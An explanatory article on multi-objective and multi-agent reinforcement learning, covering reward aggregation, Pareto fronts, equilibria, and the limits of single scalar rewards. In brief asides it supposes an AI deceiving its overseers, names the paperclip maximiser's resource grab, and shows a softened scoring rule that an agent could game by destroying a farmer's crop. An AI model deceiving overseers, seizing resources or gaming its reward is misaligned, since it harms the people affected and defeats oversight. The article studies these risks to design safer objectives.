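# Reinforcement learning with several objectives and several agents: when one reward is not enough

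## Single-agent reward maximisation and its two extensions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it receives a number (the reward) that scores the result. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that lead to more reward. Researchers have trained programs this way to play backgammon and Go, make robots walk and control traffic.

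Standard reinforcement learning has one agent and one reward number. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces that number with a list that has one entry for each objective, so task success and safety, for example, stay separate. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several learners in the same environment and gives each its own reward. Ethical and safety requirements tend to need one or both extensions because they usually involve conflicting objectives, or people and systems with different goals.

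### One agent, one number

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that gives later rewards less weight. Most definitions add a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that still matters.

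The chapter's example is an office robot that collects empty drink cans. It has two states, high battery and low battery. In either state it can search for cans or stand still and wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Searching may run a high battery down to low or drain a low one completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it. Each can earns a reward of 1 and each rescue a reward of −3.

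The textbook leaves the probabilities as symbols, so the numbers here are made up. Suppose searching brings in two cans on average and waiting brings in one. Suppose also that each search has a 50% chance of lowering the charge by one level, a search that drains the battery yields no cans, and γ is 0.9.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is one. The return is the rewards of a whole run added up with the discount applied:

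G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A can collected now therefore counts 1, a can one step later 0.9, and a can two steps later 0.81. The value of a policy in a given state is the average return that the policy earns from there. For the cautious policy just described, the two values satisfy two equations:

V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.5 × V(high) + 0.5 × V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(high)

With these numbers, the cautious policy is optimal from both states. Its value is about 13.8 from a high battery and 12.4 from a low one. A robot that always searches gets only 8.75 from a high battery, because half of its low-battery searches end in a rescue.

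*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) states that every MDP has at least one optimal policy, meaning one that no other policy beats from any state. At least one optimal policy is also deterministic and stationary, so it always picks the same action in the same state. "Best policy" therefore has a definite meaning once the goal is expressed as a single number to maximise. Whether every goal can be expressed this way, as the textbook's "reward hypothesis" claims, is a separate question.

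### A vector in place of the number

The −3 in the robot's reward makes one rescue as bad as three cans are good, and somebody had to choose that number. A multi-objective MDP leaves this trade-off open by returning a reward vector, here the number of cans and minus the number of rescues. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) compares the definitions of an MDP and a multi-objective MDP, which differ only in that the reward function of the latter gives d numbers for d objectives. The value of a policy is then also a vector. Three of the robot's policies have the following values when it starts with a high battery and both objectives are discounted in the same way.

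| Policy | Cans | Rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Search when high, recharge when low | 13.8 | 0 |
| Always search | 15.5 | 2.25 |
| Always wait | 10 | 0 |

Waiting is a mistake because the cautious policy collects more cans and needs no more rescues. The cautious policy therefore Pareto-dominates waiting. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard definition, in which a policy with value vector V dominates one with value vector V′ when Vᵢ ≥ V′ᵢ for every objective i and Vᵢ > V′ᵢ for at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto optimal policies form the Pareto front.

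Neither of the policies in the first two rows dominates the other, because constant searching collects more cans but also leads to more rescues. Unlike single numbers, vectors are only partially ordered, and the environment alone does not determine which of these two policies is better. Choosing between them requires information about what the owner wants.

A utility function u turns a vector of returns into one number and so ranks all policies. The simplest is the weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results. If each rescue counts as a loss of three cans, the weighted sum gives the original scores of 13.8 and 8.75. The two policies tie when a rescue counts as a loss of about 0.76 of a can, and below that weight constant searching scores higher. An owner who sits next to the robot and doesn't mind plugging it in might well choose a weight below 0.76.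 Vamplew and colleagues describe standard reinforcement learning as the case of a one-entry vector and a utility function that leaves the entry unchanged. For utility functions that are not weighted sums, it also matters whether the designer applies u to each run (ESR) or to the average over many runs (SER).

The second half of Littman's result also fails when rewards are vectors. Suppose the owner wants as many cans as possible but will accept at most one rescue on average, counted with the same discount. Among deterministic policies that depend only on the battery level, the best that meets this limit is the cautious one, with 13.8 cans. The robot can do better by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each run and remembering the result, so that it searches constantly with probability 4/9 and follows the cautious policy otherwise. It then averages one rescue and about 14.6 cans. Hayes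 and colleagues point out that random policies can be strictly better than deterministic ones when there are several objectives, and that it can also help a policy to keep track of the rewards already received. Users may not accept a random policy, however. The guide gives the example of medical treatment, where patients would probably object to a medicine chosen at random.

### Several agents in place of one

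The other extension keeps each reward a single number but adds agents. In a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, each agent has its own set of actions and its own reward function. All agents act at once, and the next state and every agent's reward depend on the combination of their actions. An MDP is a Markov game in which only one agent has any choices to make.

Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, sort these games by their rewards. In cooperative games all agents share one reward function, in competitive games one agent's win is another's loss, and in mixed games anything goes. They also give an example small enough to work through by hand. Two commuters travel from the same place to the same destination, each by taxi or by train. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, and if both commuters choose it they split the fare. A train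 ticket costs 5 and the journey takes 30 minutes. The original keeps cost and time apart. Pricing a minute at 0.5 for both commuters turns each outcome into one number apiece, with commuter X's listed first:

| | Y takes the taxi | Y takes the train |
|---|---|---|
| **X takes the taxi** | −15, −15 | −25, −20 |
| **X takes the train** | −20, −25 | −20, −20 |

X does better in the taxi if Y takes the taxi (−15 against −20), and better on the train if Y takes the train (−20 against −25). So X has no best policy until Y's is fixed, and the same is true for Y. At a price of 1 per minute, however, the taxi is better for each commuter whatever the other does, so each has a best policy regardless of the other's.

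Game theory's usual substitute for the best policy is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The commuter game has three equilibria, in which both take the taxi, both take the train, or each chooses by tossing a fair coin. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. He also remarked that different equilibria can give the players different rewards, except in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The commuters each lose 15 in the shared taxi and 20 on the train, yet one who switches from the train to the taxi alone loses more than 20. Social dilemmas, in which selfish choices leave everybody worse off, are a harsher version of the same problem.

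Littman used a simplified two-player soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid to show how single-agent learning can fail when there is an opponent. He trained a policy with Q-learning, a standard single-agent method that estimates the value of each action in each state, against an opponent that moved at random. The trained policy won 99.4% of its games against a random opponent. He then froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the policy won no games against this challenger. Littman attributes this mostly to Q-learning being designed to find deterministic policies, because every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence, much as "always play rock" loses to paper.

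Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, evaluates each policy against its worst-case opponent and can learn to randomise. Its two policies won 35.0% and 37.5% against challengers trained in the same way. In theory they should have broken even, and Littman attributes the shortfall to training that had not yet converged.

Planning for the worst opponent makes sense when the opponent is out to win. The commuters are not enemies, and the theory is less helpful for games like theirs. These games do have an equilibrium in which every policy depends only on the current state. But Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, prove that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete, so there is probably no fast general algorithm for it. A designer also cannot count on learning agents to reach an equilibrium. The adjustment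 process in Nash's own proof fails to converge to one, and Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, show that the same failure extends to any process meeting a minimal set of conditions. They conclude that Nash equilibrium is an incomplete description of what agents may do in the long run. An equilibrium is stable once reached, but learners may not reach it, and it may not be a desirable outcome.

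### Origins

Game theorists studied both extensions before reinforcement learning researchers did. Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, studied repeated games in which each round pays a vector. When the payoff is a single number, the minimax theorem gives the payoff a player can force in one round. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) explains that this fails for vectors, since simple counterexamples show that a player may be unable to force the payoff into a target set in one round. Blackwell instead asked when a player can bring the average payoff towards the set over many rounds, and he found an exact condition for closed convex sets. Littman brought Markov games to machine learning in 1994. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he admits that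 he had thought of them as a generalisation of MDPs and learned only later that stochastic games predate MDPs, which date from 1957. Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998), extended learning algorithms to reward vectors. Their example is a hungry ass between two plates of food, either of which may be stolen while it eats from the other. They rank its policies first by whether it eats enough to live and then by how few plates it loses. Mannor and Shimkin (2001), in *The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two extensions by using Blackwell's theory to steer the average reward vector of a Markov game into a target set. Roijers and colleagues later surveyed the single-agent side in 2013, and Rădulescu and colleagues surveyed the multi-agent side in 2020. The journal version of the practical guide by Hayes and colleagues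 appeared in 2022.

### The order of decisions

Hayes and colleagues recommend that a designer start by collecting what is known about the user's utility function and deciding which kinds of policy are acceptable, including whether policies may be random. These two steps determine whether the solution is a single policy or a set to choose from. The designer picks an algorithm only after this is settled and, if the algorithm produces several policies, also picks a way for the user to select one. An older approach assumed from the start that the solution was the whole Pareto front. Hayes and colleagues object that the front is often too large to compute, and that the effort may go into policies of little use to the user.

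Those steps assume that the problem needs several objectives, and they mostly assume one agent and one user. A reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, one of the guide's examples, requires more decisions. Its designer must first decide whether a single reward can cover power, irrigation and flood risk. If it can't, the designer must choose how to combine them, perhaps by using fixed weights or putting flood safety ahead of everything else, and that choice limits which training methods will work. If another learning system controls a dam downstream, each policy has to perform well while both are changing. Farmers, power customers and people living on the shore will also rank the outcomes differently, so someone must decide whose ranking counts. The guide suggests leaving that to a local council or government. Testing comes last, but if a test produces an unexpected flood, the designer will have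 to revisit an earlier choice.

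## Deciding whether one reward number is enough

In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*). If Sutton is right, a designer whose reward misses some objectives should look for a better single reward rather than use several.

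### The case for one number

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) suggests that perception, memory, language, social skill and most other abilities arise because an agent in a complex world needs them to maximise its reward. A squirrel whose only goal is to minimise hunger must still recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about where they are. The paper's best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned to balance territory against influence without anyone choosing a weight for either.

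A good argument against splitting up a reward too early is that some lists of objectives are lists of means to one final goal. A reward for that goal lets the agent work out the trade-offs, and the agent may well do this better than a designer who picks weights by hand.

Silver and colleagues separate their claim from the reward hypothesis in a footnote. The reward hypothesis is about whether rewards can express every goal, while their claim is about the abilities that come from pursuing any one goal, so either could be true without the other. They still think a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and risk-averse or risk-seeking utilities. In their view, it can also convey human judgements, such as a thumbs-up or a survey answer, for goals that people recognise but cannot define.

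About weighted combinations they are exactly right. If the agent receives w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ at every step, its return is

G = Σ γᵗ(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂

and averages over many runs add up in the same way. An agent trained on the combined reward therefore ranks every policy, good or bad, just as an owner with those weights would.

### Objections from multi-objective research

Silver and colleagues also prefer the single number because it is general. They argue that a solution to a special case seldom generalises, whereas a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that methods for vector rewards are more general still, because they also cover single rewards. That doesn't settle much, since a more general method can still be worse at the common case.

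One objection, which is correct, is that a weighted sum can't single out some policies an owner may prefer. Suppose three policies have average returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives, and the owner wants neither objective neglected. With weights w and 1 − w, the policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced policy. An owner who cares only about averages can instead toss a coin between the two extreme policies, which averages (5, 5) and beats (4, 4) on both objectives. But a weighted sum can't single out the coin toss either, because it ties with both extremes at equal weights and loses to one of them at any other weights. Similarly, the can robot's random policy, which is the best one under a limit of one rescue on average, can at most tie for first place.

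Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with separate objectives adapts faster when its goals change. A robot that has learned only total scores has 13.8 for the cautious policy and 8.75 for constant searching. If its owner lowers the penalty for a rescue to half a can, the robot can't update those totals, because it has no record of how much of the 8.75 came from cans. A robot that has stored cans and rescues separately can immediately calculate that constant searching now scores about 14.4, and switch to it. An agent with a single reward could also adapt if it observed the current weights and learned a policy for each setting, but training it that way still requires somebody to measure the objectives separately.

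Vamplew and colleagues don't test their claim that several rewards are usually easier to specify than one, but the difficulty of specifying a single reward is familiar. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats an earlier remark that it is hard to put a dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a dropped fork. Writing separate rewards lets someone other than the engineer decide later how much each one counts. Vamplew and colleagues think this matters for a self-driving car, whose engineers are mostly neither ethicists nor lawyers and may not bear responsibility for how the car is used. However, somebody still has to supply a utility function before the car can choose a route, and each reward can be wrong in a different way.

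Separate objectives also allow better explanations. An agent with several objectives can report which one it gave up for which, and what it would have done under a different trade-off, while an agent with a single reward can report only what it perceived and that its action had the highest expected reward. This argument is convincing, but it also applies to an agent that combines its objectives by a weighted sum, as long as it keeps the separate estimates.

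The safety objection starts from an example that Silver and colleagues meant to be encouraging. An agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues point out that this closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They want the agent to treat safety and ethics as separate objectives. This helps only with harms the designer thought to list, and the designer could also subtract those from a single reward. Their second example makes a stronger case for separate objectives. A parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh animal safety against production. A system with separate objectives can detect that it lacks information about which trade-off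 its owners want, and can hand the decision to a person or shut down safely. Vamplew and colleagues propose that overseers then review what happened and adjust the utility function or the list of objectives. They concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers, in which case their scheme would not guarantee safety.

They also argue from biology. Animals seem to have no fixed exchange rate between food, water and safety from pain, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. However, a single Markov reward can represent this if the state includes how hungry the animal is.

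Most of these objections are reasons to keep objectives separate during training and reporting, even if the owner is content with a weighted sum. Only the limits of weighted sums count against Sutton's hypothesis. The strength of that objection depends on which preferences an owner can reasonably have, and economists have a precise theory of reasonable preferences.

### The axioms behind a single number

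John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, worked out in the 1940s when a number can stand in for a person's preferences. Their theory is about lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities over outcomes. It has four axioms, which Bowling and colleagues illustrate with an apple, a banana and chocolate:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being equally happy with an apple and a banana is allowed, but having no view is not.
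- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate, whatever the coin's odds.
- Continuity: if the apple is best, the banana in between and the chocolate worst, some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

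Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average u. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its scale.

For an agent that acts over time, Bowling and colleagues take the outcomes to be whole histories of observations and actions. The four axioms then already yield a reward of a sort. At each step the designer can pay the agent the change in utility, u(history with the new step) − u(history before it), and these payments add up to the utility of the whole history. The trouble is that such a reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start. A Markov reward needs another axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. They state it in terms of lotteries, but it is easier to read in terms of utilities. For any step t and any two continuations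 A and B,

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. Putting step t in front may shrink the owner's preference for A over B by a discount factor, but it can't reverse that preference. If B is the empty history, with a utility of zero, the equation becomes

u(t then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

with r(t) = u(t). This is the usual rule for a discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. (People who discount at different rates raise a separate problem.) Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward and a discount function of this kind exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms, and they have formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

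So the reward hypothesis is true for some preferences and false for others, and a designer can check which axiom a requirement breaks. The can robot's owner, who accepts at most one rescue on average, prefers the cautious policy to constant searching, which averages 2.25 rescues. Suppose each policy is mixed with the cautious one, which has a 60% chance of being used. The first mixture is still the cautious policy, which averages 13.8 cans. The second averages 0.9 rescues, which is within the limit, and about 14.5 cans, so the owner now prefers it. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar example and show that constraints can also break continuity.

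A risk-averse owner might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. Averaging the square root of each run's return ranks the reliable policy higher, 2.24 against 1.66. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that no Markov reward can have this square root as its return in every possible run, at least when γ is 0.5 or more. Taking the square root keeps the runs in the same order, but if two Markov rewards put all possible runs in the same order, one's return must be a rescaled and shifted version of the other's.

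This theorem is compatible with the claim by Silver and colleagues that a single number can represent risk-averse utilities. The theorem covers only Markov rewards, while in their set-up the environment issues the reward and may base it on the entire history. If the state records the return so far, one number is enough, because the designer can give the square root of the return as the reward at the end of a run. Adding memory doesn't help when a requirement violates independence or continuity, because then there is no utility function over histories for the reward to represent.

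Completeness also has critics. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and they ask whether this is always appropriate. Happiness and justice, for example, may not be comparable at all. A designer who can't compare two outcomes must still deploy a policy, which will produce one of them. Keeping the reward as a vector is useful because it postpones the comparison and lets someone else make it, but the comparison still has to be made.

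### An outcome that no gain can offset

Safety requirements often forbid an outcome no matter what could be gained by risking it, and this violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the idea as an axiom called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any lottery with even the smallest chance of it is worse than every lottery without it.

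Suppose the can robot has three possible outcomes: it collects 100 cans, collects one can, or injures someone. Continuity implies that some gamble between 100 cans and an injury is as good as one can for certain. Under Safety First there is no such gamble, because the gamble is worse than one can if it carries any chance of injury and better if it carries none. A large penalty doesn't reproduce this preference, because under any finite penalty the robot will accept a small enough chance of injury to collect one more can. For example, if the penalty for an injury equals the reward for a million cans, a one-in-two-million chance of injury lowers the expected reward by only half a can, so the robot will take that risk for one more can.

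Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that, without assuming continuity, preferences that satisfy the other three axioms still have a utility, but it is a vector. These vectors are compared lexicographically, by the first entry, then by the second if the first entries are tied, and so on. Hausner's theorem does not specify the number of entries. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two are enough when there is one infinitely bad outcome and continuity holds among all the others. The infinitely bad outcome has utility (−1, 0), and every other outcome has utility (0, u′), where u′ is its ordinary utility. The average of the first entry is then minus the probability of the infinitely bad outcome, so a policy that brings one can with a 0.09% chance of injury ranks above one that brings 100 cans with a 0.1% chance.

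They extend this to sequences of decisions and find that much of the standard theory still holds. With discount factors below 1, every finite lexicographic MDP has a deterministic, stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state. MDPs with constraints on averages lack this guarantee, and their best policies may have to randomise. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to constraints violating independence, which lexicographic rules satisfy.

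According to the same paper, lexicographic objectives suit only goals that people truly refuse to trade off, which may be uncommon, and a simpler scalar reward may be enough in a single known environment. That possibility affects how much the choice between them matters ethically, since a finite penalty can be large enough to make the safest policy optimal in one particular MDP.

### Which rankings one reward can reproduce

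Skalse and Abate start with several Markov rewards and a rule that ranks all stationary policies, including random ones, by their average returns J₁, …, Jₖ. They ask whether a single Markov reward on the same states and actions could produce the same ranking. They prove that this is possible only if the ranking matches that of a weighted sum, w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ.

The proof relies on a policy's average return depending only on how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by its reward, so it is a linear function of the counts. A single reward that reproduces the ranking must give equal scores to any two policies with the same J₁, …, Jₖ, because the ranking depends only on those values. Skalse and Abate show that the policies fill enough of the space of visit counts for this property to hold across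 the whole space. A linear function that stays constant whenever k other linear functions do must be a weighted sum of them, so the single reward's return must be a weighted sum of J₁, …, Jₖ.

The result rules out most alternatives a designer might consider. Each has exceptions, but in those cases the rule no longer has any effect.

| Rule for ranking policies | Axiom it breaks | When one Markov reward still works |
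|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic order | Continuity | The objectives always agree, always conflict, or never vary |
| Maximin: highest worst objective | Independence | One objective is never above any of the others |
| Number of thresholds reached | Independence | No policy choice changes whether a threshold is reached |
| Maximise one objective subject to a minimum on another | Independence and continuity | The two objectives rank policies alike, or the minimum is always met or never exceeded |

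Lexicographic order, in which the second objective only breaks ties in the first, shows why a single reward is so limited. A single reward that respects this order can never contradict the first objective. Skalse and Abate use an earlier theorem to show that such a reward must then rank all policies exactly as the first objective does, including ties. It therefore cannot break those ties as the second objective requires.

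Skalse and Abate's result is related to Harsanyi's theorem in economics on combining people's utilities. They had to prove their version separately because an MDP can have infinitely many possible runs, and its policies can produce only some of the probability distributions over those runs.

### Picking one policy or ranking them all

The theorem seems to conflict with a much simpler fact. Any deterministic, stationary policy is optimal if the agent gets a reward of 0 whenever it does what that policy would do, and −1 otherwise. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, and they call the question of what rewards can express rather trivial if a task is defined as making such a policy optimal.

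Both results are correct because they use different standards. A defender of the single number can settle for a reward that ranks the right policy first, while Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies in the right order. To show how much these standards differ, the table compares the can robot's original reward with a reward of 0 for copying the cautious policy and −1 for departing from it. All values assume the battery starts high.

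| Policy | Cans minus 3 per rescue | 0 or −1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Search when high, recharge when low | 13.8 | 0 |
| Always wait | 10 | −10 |
| Always search | 8.75 | −4.5 |

The same policy is best under both rewards, but the other two rank differently. The waiting robot departs from the cautious policy at every step, whereas the searching robot departs from it only when its battery is low, which is exactly when it does the damage.

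How a reward ranks suboptimal policies matters only when training stops short of the optimum. Skalse and Abate observe that finding the best policy overall is usually infeasible in a task such as robotics, so the designer gets whatever policy the algorithm had reached when it stopped. With the 0 or −1 reward, an algorithm that had found only the two flawed policies would choose constant searching, and the owner would regularly have to rescue the robot. Abel and colleagues make a similar point about a small grid with a goal and a fire. A task defined as "reach the goal as fast as possible" does not distinguish a robot that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start.

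The 0 or −1 reward is also somewhat circular, since the designer must already know the best policy to write it. Silver and colleagues concede that such a reward can encode any behaviour, but say their hypothesis is meant to be much stronger.

Even under the weaker standard, a reward cannot express every preference. Abel and colleagues note that no reward can make a policy strictly better than another that differs from it only in states the agent never reaches. This limit is harmless, and Bowling and colleagues reply that such a preference isn't about outcomes. Sets of acceptable policies are a more serious problem. Suppose a robot on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes the same way. If going left and going up are both optimal everywhere, then so is any mixture of the two, including policies that change direction. Bowling and colleagues find that a two-state version of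 this problem violates temporal γ-indifference. A later construction can repair the problem by adding information to the state. A Markov reward also cannot make a random policy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, the only optimal one.

To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies only had to beat the unacceptable ones, without also having to tie with each other. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose. Their test either constructs a suitable reward or reports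 that none exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but it needs a complete model of the environment. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward that works in all of them.

Some requirements inherently depend on the environment. For example, "You should always be able to return to the start" is about what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and show that each has an equivalent ordinary reward in any one known environment, but that, trivial cases aside, no single reward works in all environments. To write the reward, the designer would have to list every state from which return is possible, and the list would be out of date once a door was locked. Splitting the reward into more objectives does not obviously help.

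Most designers probably don't need the stricter standard. No training run compares all possible policies, so the reward only has to rank the ones the run might plausibly end with, and a weighted sum may get that order nearly right. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an owner loses by approximating a rule such as maximin with one reward.

### Questions to ask of a task

Bowling and colleagues mention an autonomous taxi that runs between an airport and a university and must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Its designer could ask the following questions.

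- Are the objectives all means to one thing that the operator can measure? If only profit mattered, the designer could reward profit and let the taxi work out the rest, as AlphaZero did with territory and influence. Injuries presumably matter beyond what they cost the company.
- Would the operator accept a one-in-a-billion increase in the chance of a crash to arrive a minute sooner? Anyone who sends a taxi onto the road at all accepts risks of about this kind. Safety then has a price, even if a very high one, and a large penalty describes the operator better than a lexicographic order.
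- Does the price stay the same? Ten minutes' delay may cost nothing until the passenger misses a flight. One number can still work, but the state must include the departure time.
- Does a limit apply to each trip or to the average over all trips? The designer can build a limit per trip into the reward, as a penalty, if the state records the energy used so far. A limit on the fleet's average breaks independence and needs a method designed for constraints.
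- Is any requirement about what the taxi could do? "Always be able to stop in time" depends on the road surface, so a reward written for dry roads will be wrong on ice.
- How does the reward rank bad taxis? The designer can write down a few, such as one that never leaves the depot, one that speeds and one that brakes at green lights, then compute their returns and compare the order with the operator's own. With the can robot, three policies were enough to expose a faulty reward.
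- Will the weights change, or will someone ask why the taxi did what it did? If so, it is worth recording safety, time and energy separately even when a weighted sum is the right rule.

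## Choosing how to combine the objectives

A designer who keeps the objectives separate still needs a rule for using them to rank policies. Every such rule contains a moral or safety judgement, sometimes one the designer did not intend.

Suppose an automatic irrigation system supplies two farms, owned by Ana and Ben. Its two objectives are their harvests, in tonnes of crops per season. It can send all the water to Ana, send it all to Ben, or divide it and lose much of it in a leaky channel. These three policies give harvests of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the same numbers as in the earlier example of what weighted sums miss. The table shows which policy each rule chooses when the system may not randomise, where A is Ana's harvest and B is Ben's.

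| Rule | Formula | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | ½A + ½B | (10, 0) or (0, 10) |
| Maximin | min(A, B) | (4, 4) |
| Nash social welfare | log A + log B | (4, 4) |
| Thresholds at 5 tonnes | how many of A and B are at least 5 | (10, 0) or (0, 10) |
| Lexicographic, Ana first | highest A, then highest B | (10, 0) |
| Constraint | highest A with B ≥ 4 | (4, 4) |

### Weighted sums

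A weighted sum, u(V) = w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ, expresses the judgement that a large enough gain for one person makes up for any loss to another, at a fixed exchange rate. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes such linear rules as by far the most popular for multi-objective problems. They are the right choice when the exchange rate exists. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), a mine produces several minerals whose prices change daily. The weights are the prices, and the sum is the money the mine earns.

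Outcomes need not change in proportion to an objective's weight, so the weight should not be read as a measure of importance. If Ana's harvest has weight w and Ben's has 1 − w, Ana gets all the water when w is above one half, and Ben gets it all when w is below. Raising w from 0.51 to 0.99 changes nothing, while lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 takes away Ana's whole harvest. Hayes and colleagues similarly warn that doubling the reward for power at a power station need not double its output.

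A weight also changes its meaning when somebody rescales a reward. Suppose an engineer starts recording Ben's harvest in 100 kg sacks instead of tonnes. His 10 tonnes now count as 100, so with equal weights the system sends him all the water, although nobody has decided that he matters more. To keep the old balance, the engineer must divide the weight on Ben's harvest by ten.

### Maximin and its softer versions

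Under maximin, u(V) = min(V₁, …, Vₙ), a policy's value is the return it gives the worst-off person. The same formula suits a designer who is unsure how the environment works. If each entry of V is the return under a different model of the environment, maximin gives what *Robust Markov Decision Processes* calls a robust MDP, in which the agent maximizes its return under the worst model. A weighted sum would instead average over the models, as if the designer knew how likely each one was.

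Maximin gives no credit for helping anyone except the worst-off. It ranks (4, 4) and (4, 100) equally, and it prefers (4.1, 4.1) to both. Breaking ties in favour of the next-worst-off person would put (4, 100) above (4, 4), but still below (4.1, 4.1). *Super-Nash Performance* (2019) argues that the criterion is too pessimistic and gives no guidance on how a society should allocate limited resources, since money spent on medical research, for example, might save more lives later.

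Softer versions still favour the worst-off but let large gains to others count. One family, α-fairness, adds up a transformed return for each person. *[Re] FairDICE* (2026) gives the formula:

uᵢ(x) = x^(1−α) / (1 − α), or log x when α = 1

When α is 0, this is a plain sum, and as α grows, the ranking approaches maximin. In the two-farm example, dividing the water becomes the best choice once α exceeds about 0.24. The logarithmic case is Nash social welfare. Its advantage is that changing the unit of Ben's harvest doesn't affect the ranking, because it adds the same constant to every policy's score. However, logarithms need positive returns, so the rule cannot handle an objective that consists of penalties. It also ranks a policy last if it leaves anyone with nothing, so (0.001, 0.001) ranks above (10, 0).

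Skalse and Abate suggest another softened maximin, a weighted average in which low returns get more weight:

u(V) = Σ Vᵢe^(−αVᵢ) / Σ e^(−αVᵢ)

This formula is smooth, which helps training, but its score can fall when one harvest grows. With α = 1, harvests of (4, 6) score 4.24 and harvests of (4, 10) score 4.01, so an agent could raise its score by destroying part of Ben's crop. A designer who softens a rule should check that the score still rises whenever one objective improves and the others stay the same.

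The Tchebycheff rule measures how far each person falls short of an ideal point p and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

u(V) = −maxᵢ wᵢ|pᵢ − Vᵢ|

The survey's version adds a very small multiple of the total shortfall to break ties. With an ideal of 10 tonnes each and equal weights of one half, (4, 4) scores −3 and the other two policies score −5. By varying the weights, a designer can make any Pareto-optimal policy score highest, which weighted sums can't do. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) constructs a small case where two measures of unfairness conflict and weighted sums find only two of the three policies worth considering. The paper recommends the Tchebycheff rule. The difficulty is choosing the ideal. If Ben's ideal rises to 20 tonnes, he gets all the water.

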